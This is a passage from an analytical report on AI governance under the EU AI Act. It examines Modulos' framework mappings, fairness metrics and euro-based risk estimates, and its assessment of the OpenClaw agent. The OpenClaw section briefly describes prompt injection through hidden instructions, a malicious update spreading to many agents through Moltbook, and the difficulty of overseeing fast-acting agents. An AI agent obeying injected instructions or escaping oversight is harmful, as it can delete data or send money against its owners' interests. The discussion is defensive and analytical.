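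Modulos overstates one gap. In February 2026 it said that ISO/IEC 42001 had no equivalent for supply chain requirements, but its own comparison of frameworks lists third-party AI among the annex's topics. The company probably already has some supplier checks and needs to extend them, for example to the maker of the language model inside its tool.

The company could save itself work later by planning for retraining. If it describes an update in advance, with the expected change in performance and the tests it will run, it can include that update in the original conformity assessment. EN 18286 also has a framework for consulting affected people from the start of a project. For this tool, that means consulting job applicants, or people who can speak for them, as well as the employers who will pay for it.

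The most likely serious incident for a recruitment tool is a breach of fundamental rights law, such as discrimination against older applicants, which the provider normally has 15 days to report. Modulos mentions a two-day limit only for disruption of critical infrastructure, but Article 73 of the Act also applies it to a "widespread infringement", which a biased tool could cause if employers in several countries use it. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, suggests drafting serious incident reports within 72 hours of detection, a day longer than the Act would allow in such a case.

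Once all this is in place, the company has a quality management system that fits Article 17. It still has to complete the conformity assessment for the tool itself by December 2027.

### Counting shared controls

In Modulos' *AI Governance Taxonomy*, the data scientist Pierre Oberholzer split each framework into small tasks and found that 65 of the 128 controls for the AI Act also served ISO/IEC 42001. He concluded that a company with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would save half its time, which he called a "rough assumption". The estimate is very rough because it treats every control as the same amount of work, even though publishing a policy takes far less time than testing a model for bias.

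The company's later comparison repeats the count but mistakenly lists 21 controls as unique to the NIST framework. By its own totals, only six can be unique, and the other 15 must be shared. ISO/IEC 42001 would then cover 80 of the 86 NIST controls, so an organization that has implemented the ISO standard would have little left to do for NIST.

On its current product page, Modulos says that 102 of its 132 AI Act controls also serve another framework. Each of the 102 appears in at least one other framework in the company's library of 26, which includes drafts of the European standards for the Act itself, so the figure doesn't measure overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 alone. Modulos also says on the page that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act share no controls at the level of individual systems. Yet in 2024 it assigned its main example of a shared control, documenting how a company manages bias, to both.

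ISO/IEC 42001 did not change in between, so the difference comes from how Modulos does the mapping. The most useful fact on the page is that only 36 of the 132 controls also belong to EN 18286. This suggests that most of the work for the Act lies outside the quality management system, even when a provider uses the right standard for that system.

### Schawinski's committee role and the Modulos certificate

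According to Modulos, Schawinski and Andrea Basso, who chairs the company's advisory board, serve as experts in two JTC 21 working groups. Working Group 3 covers engineering aspects, and Working Group 4 covers foundational and societal aspects. Working Group 2 produced EN 18286, the standard Schawinski recommends, so his role doesn't show that he helped write it, though it does give him a closer view of the drafts than most advisers have.

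It also means he helps develop standards for which his company sells software. This is common because standards committees depend on industry experts, but outsiders need to be able to see who shaped a text. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

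The Modulos platform has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, number 213-001/24, from the certification body CertX. Modulos describes this as a "product conformity certification", in which the certifier assesses a tool against the standard, and says it was the first under a scheme called CertX-AI V1.0. The certificate therefore covers the software and does not show that Modulos as an organisation runs a certified management system, that customers who use the platform will pass their own audits, or that any AI system complies with the Act.

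Most readers will know ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for organisations, so a product certificate against it invites the confusion that Modulos warns about. In its account of the Florence session, Modulos explains that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system, but ends by describing itself as "Europe's first ISO 42001-certified AI governance platform". A buyer who gives weight to the certificate should ask for the CertX criteria and find out which functions the certifier tested.

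### When ISO/IEC 42001 is the better start

The case for starting with ISO/IEC 42001 is strongest for companies that only use AI. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to both buyers and builders, while EN 18286 is for providers and is of little use to a bank that buys all its AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is also the better choice for a provider without high-risk systems. Naderi and colleagues estimate that such a provider could apply about 47 percent of EN 18286 as written and another 37 percent after reinterpretation, but that the remaining 16 percent, the regulatory core, would no longer make sense.

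An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is also useful outside Europe. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, has done some of the work: Schawinski's company counts 104 controls for ISO/IEC 42001, 60 of which also serve the security standard. For a US company with no business in the EU and no customers asking for a certificate, the NIST framework is a cheaper place to begin.

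A provider that has a high-risk system but no management system has less time to spare. Modulos estimates that certification takes nine to 15 months from scratch, or six to nine with ISO/IEC 27001 in place. Its customer Xayn was ready for the audit in four weeks, but already had a management system running when the project began. The duties for recruitment and credit scoring apply in 12 months, so a provider that finishes the ISO certificate before turning to the Act could have no time left. It would do better to build the shared parts of the management system once, to the requirements of EN 18286, and book the ISO audit when a customer asks for the certificate.

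## Measuring and monitoring the risks of an AI system

Schawinski treats AI governance as engineering work that continues as long as a system is in use. In his interview with Fiddler, he advised companies to start by listing what could go wrong. A customer chatbot, for example, might insult people, leak personal data or accidentally sell the company for a dollar. The team then estimates how likely each event is and how much damage it would do, chooses a technical measure such as a filter on the chatbot's answers, and tests how well it works. He said such a measure mitigates a risk but does not eliminate it. The team therefore keeps monitoring, because models "start misbehaving after some time", and repeats the steps when a risk exceeds the limit.

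This is close to the risk management that Article 9 of the Act requires for high-risk systems. The Act doesn't say where the limits should be, so companies have to set most of them.

### How a failed test reopens a control

Modulos illustrates the monitoring step with invented data on its product page. On 31 August a control has the status "executed", with evidence attached. On 22 September an automatic test finds that live data from a new customer channel have drifted too far from the team's baseline data. The platform sets the control back to "not executed", records the reason and notifies the control's owner. Because the control serves both the AI Act and the NIST framework, it reopens in both. The team retrains the model and sets a new baseline. On 25 September, after the test passes, the owner marks the control as executed again.

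The design addresses a real problem, since a spreadsheet completed in August would still show the control as done in late September. But an invented example can't show that the platform catches real failures, and any such test detects only what somebody chose to measure. If the team sets the new baseline by redefining "normal" as whatever arrives through the new channel, the drift test will pass even if the model still makes bad decisions there, so an auditor should also ask for the model's accuracy on that channel.

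### Representative data and fair decisions

Article 10 requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people a high-risk system affects, but sets no numerical threshold. Schawinski told Fiddler he wished there was "a nice appendix to the AI Act" with quantitative answers.

A test set may need more cases from a small group than the group's share of the population suggests. Suppose 5 percent of a lender's applicants are over 70, and its test set of 2,000 past cases includes the same share, or 100 cases. If the model gets ten of those cases wrong, its true error rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. That range is too wide to tell whether the model treats older people worse.

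Schawinski advises companies to choose a fairness metric, set a threshold and document their reasons, even if these "might not be too, too deep". He thought a company acting in good faith would do well in most cases if challenged, provided it had a process and could show signs that the process adapts. This is optimistic, because EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination even when it is unintended, so good faith does not make it lawful. A record of serious effort may still reduce a fine under the AI Act, because Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent.

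Choosing a fairness metric is harder than it sounds. Schawinski said that customers start out wanting to "just make the model fair" and then have to decide whether they prefer equality of opportunity or equality of outcome. Suppose a recruitment tool assesses 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are qualified. If it approves all the qualified applicants and rejects the rest, it treats the groups equally in one sense, because only qualification determines the result. But it approves 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.5.

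Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The company can reach 0.8 only by making decisions it knows to be wrong:

| Decision | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the qualified | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | None |
| Approve more people from B | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 18 unqualified people approved |
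| Approve fewer people from A | 37 | 30 | 0.81 | 23 qualified people refused |

In the example, the company knows who is qualified. In practice it might rely on past managers' ratings, and if those managers underrated group B, the first row only looks free of mistakes. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to check how the company defines "qualified", but it doesn't prove the tool is unfair.

### The US standard since 2024

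Schawinski told Fiddler that only the United States had a quantitative standard a company could use, namely disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group regardless of the employer's intent. The four-fifths rule for measuring disparate impact comes from employee selection guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

The federal government has since turned against the guidelines. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. OPM, the government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact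 For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to repeal its own interpretation of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027.

Workers can still sue employers for disparate impact and win. SHRM, an association for HR professionals, points out that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts and that Congress wrote this kind of liability into law in 1991. New York and New Jersey also recently expanded their own rules.

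The opinion also cites a case relevant to the last two rows of the table, in which the city of New Haven threw out a promotion test after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An American employer that changes decisions just to reach a ratio of 0.8 could face the same kind of claim. A European company can still use the ratio to decide when to investigate, but it has no legal force under the AI Act and is a poor target.

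### Pricing a risk in euros

Many companies rate AI risks on a grid of likelihood and impact coloured red, amber and green. According to Modulos, Schawinski told the supervisors in Florence that each risk should have a price in euros instead. Modulos' *Fermi Estimates for AI Risk* (2026) argues that nobody can add up colours, weigh them against the cost of a control or prove one wrong.

The company's alternative takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated the force of the first atomic bomb test from how far the blast blew scraps of paper. A Fermi estimate multiplies a short chain of factors, each of which should come from a company record, a measured sample or a named source. Here is one with invented figures for a customer chatbot:

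200,000 chats a year × 0.5% with a wrong answer × 2% of those leading to a claim × €1,500 per claim = €30,000 a year

That is 1,000 wrong answers and 20 claims. If a control costs €20,000 a year and halves the number of wrong answers, and claims fall in proportion, it saves €15,000, so the company loses €5,000 a year by buying it. The control pays for itself only if the expected loss is above €40,000 a year, for example because a claim costs more than €2,000.

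The result is very uncertain because errors in the factors multiply. The company knows how many chats it has, but each of the other three figures could be wrong by a factor of two. The loss is €240,000 if all three are twice as high and €3,750 if all three are half as high. Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. In that case, if each factor has a 90 percent chance of being within its range, the total has a 90 percent chance of being between roughly €9,000 and €100,000. Since €40,000 is well inside that range, the estimate isn't precise enough to decide whether to buy the control.

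A numerical estimate does show what to measure next, which a colour can't do. The company could have someone check a random sample of chats. But a reviewer would expect to find only about five wrong answers in 1,000 chats, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 percent. The company would need a larger sample, and should also check whether the wrong answers the control prevents are those that lead to claims or mostly harmless ones.

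In its account of the Florence session, Modulos describes only two outcomes of pricing and calls both "wins": a company cancels a bad project early, or it reduces the risk and proceeds with an understanding of what remains. The account omits at least one other outcome, in which the company trusts a figure that is badly wrong. A grid can also be useful when data are poor, and the Modulos platform still offers one alongside its automatic estimates.

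Modulos' *Put a price on every AI risk you run*, a product page, shows how those estimates change over time. In its invented example, an insurer expects 0.5 attacks a year on its claims assistant, at €400,000 each, and its controls fail to stop 45 percent of the loss, leaving an expected loss of €90,000 a year. When a test of one control fails, the software raises the unstopped share to 52 percent and the estimate to €104,000. The page doesn't explain why the failed test adds seven percentage points rather than three or 20, though the accuracy of the new estimate depends on that judgement.

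### Harm that costs the company nothing

The chatbot estimate counts only the company's losses. Of the 1,000 customers who receive a wrong answer, 980 never make a claim, and whatever they lose is counted as zero. If the company made claims harder to file, so that only 1 percent of wrong answers led to one, it would save the same €15,000 and halve its risk figure, but its customers would be worse off.

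The Act, by contrast, protects health, safety and fundamental rights. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. A control that loses the company €5,000 a year may therefore still be compulsory.

Companies can quantify more than financial loss, and the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. According to *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, this definition seems to call for a calculation, whereas fundamental rights call for a qualitative judgement. The paper also describes the danger of "risk hacking", in which companies that do their own calculations arrive at a lower risk class and lighter duties. Schawinski's gates reduce this danger because they classify a system by its legal category rather than by the financial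 loss it could cause, and a company should keep classification separate from estimating that loss.

*What is your AI liability exposure right now?* describes Modulos' free calculator as a screening tool for financial loss over one year. The calculator gives a 90 percent interval with each estimate, and it leaves out harms that nobody can price and effects that build up over several years. These limits are sensible, but they conflict with the company's claim, in its account of the Florence session, that nobody can manage a risk without a euro figure.

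In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that risk estimates need a causal scenario, from the source of a risk to the harm, and must account for events that depend on each other. Such dependence matters when a company adds up its risks. Suppose 100 systems each have a 1 percent chance of causing a €1 million loss in a year. The expected total loss is €1 million whether or not their failures are linked. If the systems fail independently, losses above €5 million will be very rare. But if they all use the same language model and fail together, the company has a 1 percent chance of losing €100 million. A board that limits only the expected loss would treat both cases the same.

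Touzet and colleagues also reviewed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. A company could do the same with Schawinski's method by first setting limits on harm to people that no saving can override, such as a maximum gap between groups' error rates. It could then use euro estimates to choose among measures that respect those limits.

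### What the OpenClaw assessment tested

OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot, is an open-source AI agent that can use its owner's computer and applications. It became very popular in January 2026, and Modulos quickly published an assessment of it, *First AI Governance Assessment of Clawdbot Reveals Major Gaps* (2026). The post credits the assessment to a company team, but the later account of the Florence session attributes it to Schawinski.

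The team set up one copy of OpenClaw in an isolated environment, with logging on and no outside connections. It then used the Modulos platform to compare OpenClaw's code and documents with several frameworks, including a list by OWASP, a software security non-profit, of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. Every relevant control came out as "Not Executed".

That result means the platform held no evidence or tests for those controls, not that ten attacks succeeded. The post reports no attack on the test copy. Reading the code was more informative. The team found no filter against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a message or document, and no limit on how fast the agent could run up costs. The security firm NCC Group likewise found that OpenClaw can't keep trusted and untrusted data apart.

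The team credited OpenClaw with good logging, automatic tests and some mathematical checks of its behaviour. It also found that the agent as shipped is not high-risk under the Act, although a plugin could make it so. The team was less fair in marking the project down for lacking the risk and impact assessments in ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard is for organisations, and Modulos itself warns against confusing an organisation with a product. In March, Modulos called the OWASP result "the state of agent governance today", which is too much to conclude from one project in one week.

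The post also gives the example of an imaginary technology company worth €10 million, whose employees run about 300 copies of OpenClaw, 60 of them in contact with customers. Modulos estimates the company's expected loss at €62,500 to €375,000 a year, but rates the likelihood of each risk only as "High" or "Medium" and doesn't show how it got from these ratings to the total. Readers therefore can't check the figure, which is the same fault Modulos finds with coloured grids.

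### Four assumptions about agents

From this work, Modulos concluded that the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 all make four assumptions that agents break:

1. Organisations know what AI they have.
2. They control what it can do.
3. AI systems operate in isolation.
4. Human oversight gives people real control.

Schawinski presented the same four in Florence. They describe practical problems well, but the rules don't simply take these things for granted. Modulos notes in the same post that ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a company to keep an inventory, which would be unnecessary if the standard's drafters assumed that every company already knew what it had. The Act's duties also apply to systems that a company has overlooked.

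The Act also applies when a system's abilities change. Modulos gives the example of a coding assistant that gains a plugin for making credit decisions. Article 25 covers this change of use, just as it covers a bank that starts scoring loan applicants with an office chatbot. But somebody has to notice the plugin, which an employee can install in minutes, so Modulos is right to recommend that companies block plugins they haven't checked.

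The claim about isolation is wrong about the Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand errors that arise from their interaction with other systems, and the technical documentation must describe such interactions. But there is a real gap, because each provider is responsible for its own system. When Modulos wrote its post, OpenClaw agents were fetching new instructions every four hours from Moltbook, a social network for agents, so one malicious update could have reached tens of thousands of agents at once. Assessing each agent separately could miss that risk.

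Modulos illustrates the problem of oversight with an agent that takes 50 actions a minute. Someone approving each one would have 1.2 seconds per decision and 24,000 decisions in an eight-hour day. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them, but it doesn't require approval of every action. It also warns about people's tendency to trust automated results too much. For an agent, oversight could mean a fixed list of permitted actions, a stop button and human approval only for risky steps. Modulos suggests confirming payments through a separate channel that the agent can't reach.

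A larger gap is that Articles 9, 14 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems, and from December 2027 at the earliest. An office agent that deletes files or sends money to a fraudster may never fall under them. A company needs its own rules for such agents even if it complies fully with the Act.

### Eight items for a supervisor

The Florence session ended with a list of evidence that, according to Modulos, supervisors should now demand from financial institutions. Several items go beyond the Act:

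| Evidence | Closest duty in the Act |
|---|---|
| Complete AI inventory with risk classes | No general duty |
| Model and system cards that describe purpose, training and limits | Technical documentation (Article 11) |
| Data sheets with origins and bias checks | Data governance (Article 10) |
| Fairness analysis with the chosen metric, reasons and trade-offs | Bias checks (Article 10), but no set metric |
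| Risk assessments in money | Risk management (Article 9), but not in money |
| Continuous monitoring with drift detection | Monitoring by providers (Article 72) and deployers (Article 26) |
| Incident procedures with tested escalation | Reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) |
| Agent logs with every action, time, input and output | Automatic logs (Article 12), in less detail |

The duties in the right-hand column apply to high-risk systems, and many fall on the provider. A bank that buys its AI can't describe the training data unless the supplier discloses them, so it should ask for the cards and data sheets before signing the contract. It should also switch on detailed logs before an agent starts work, because it can write a missing risk assessment later but can't recover a record of actions that nobody logged.
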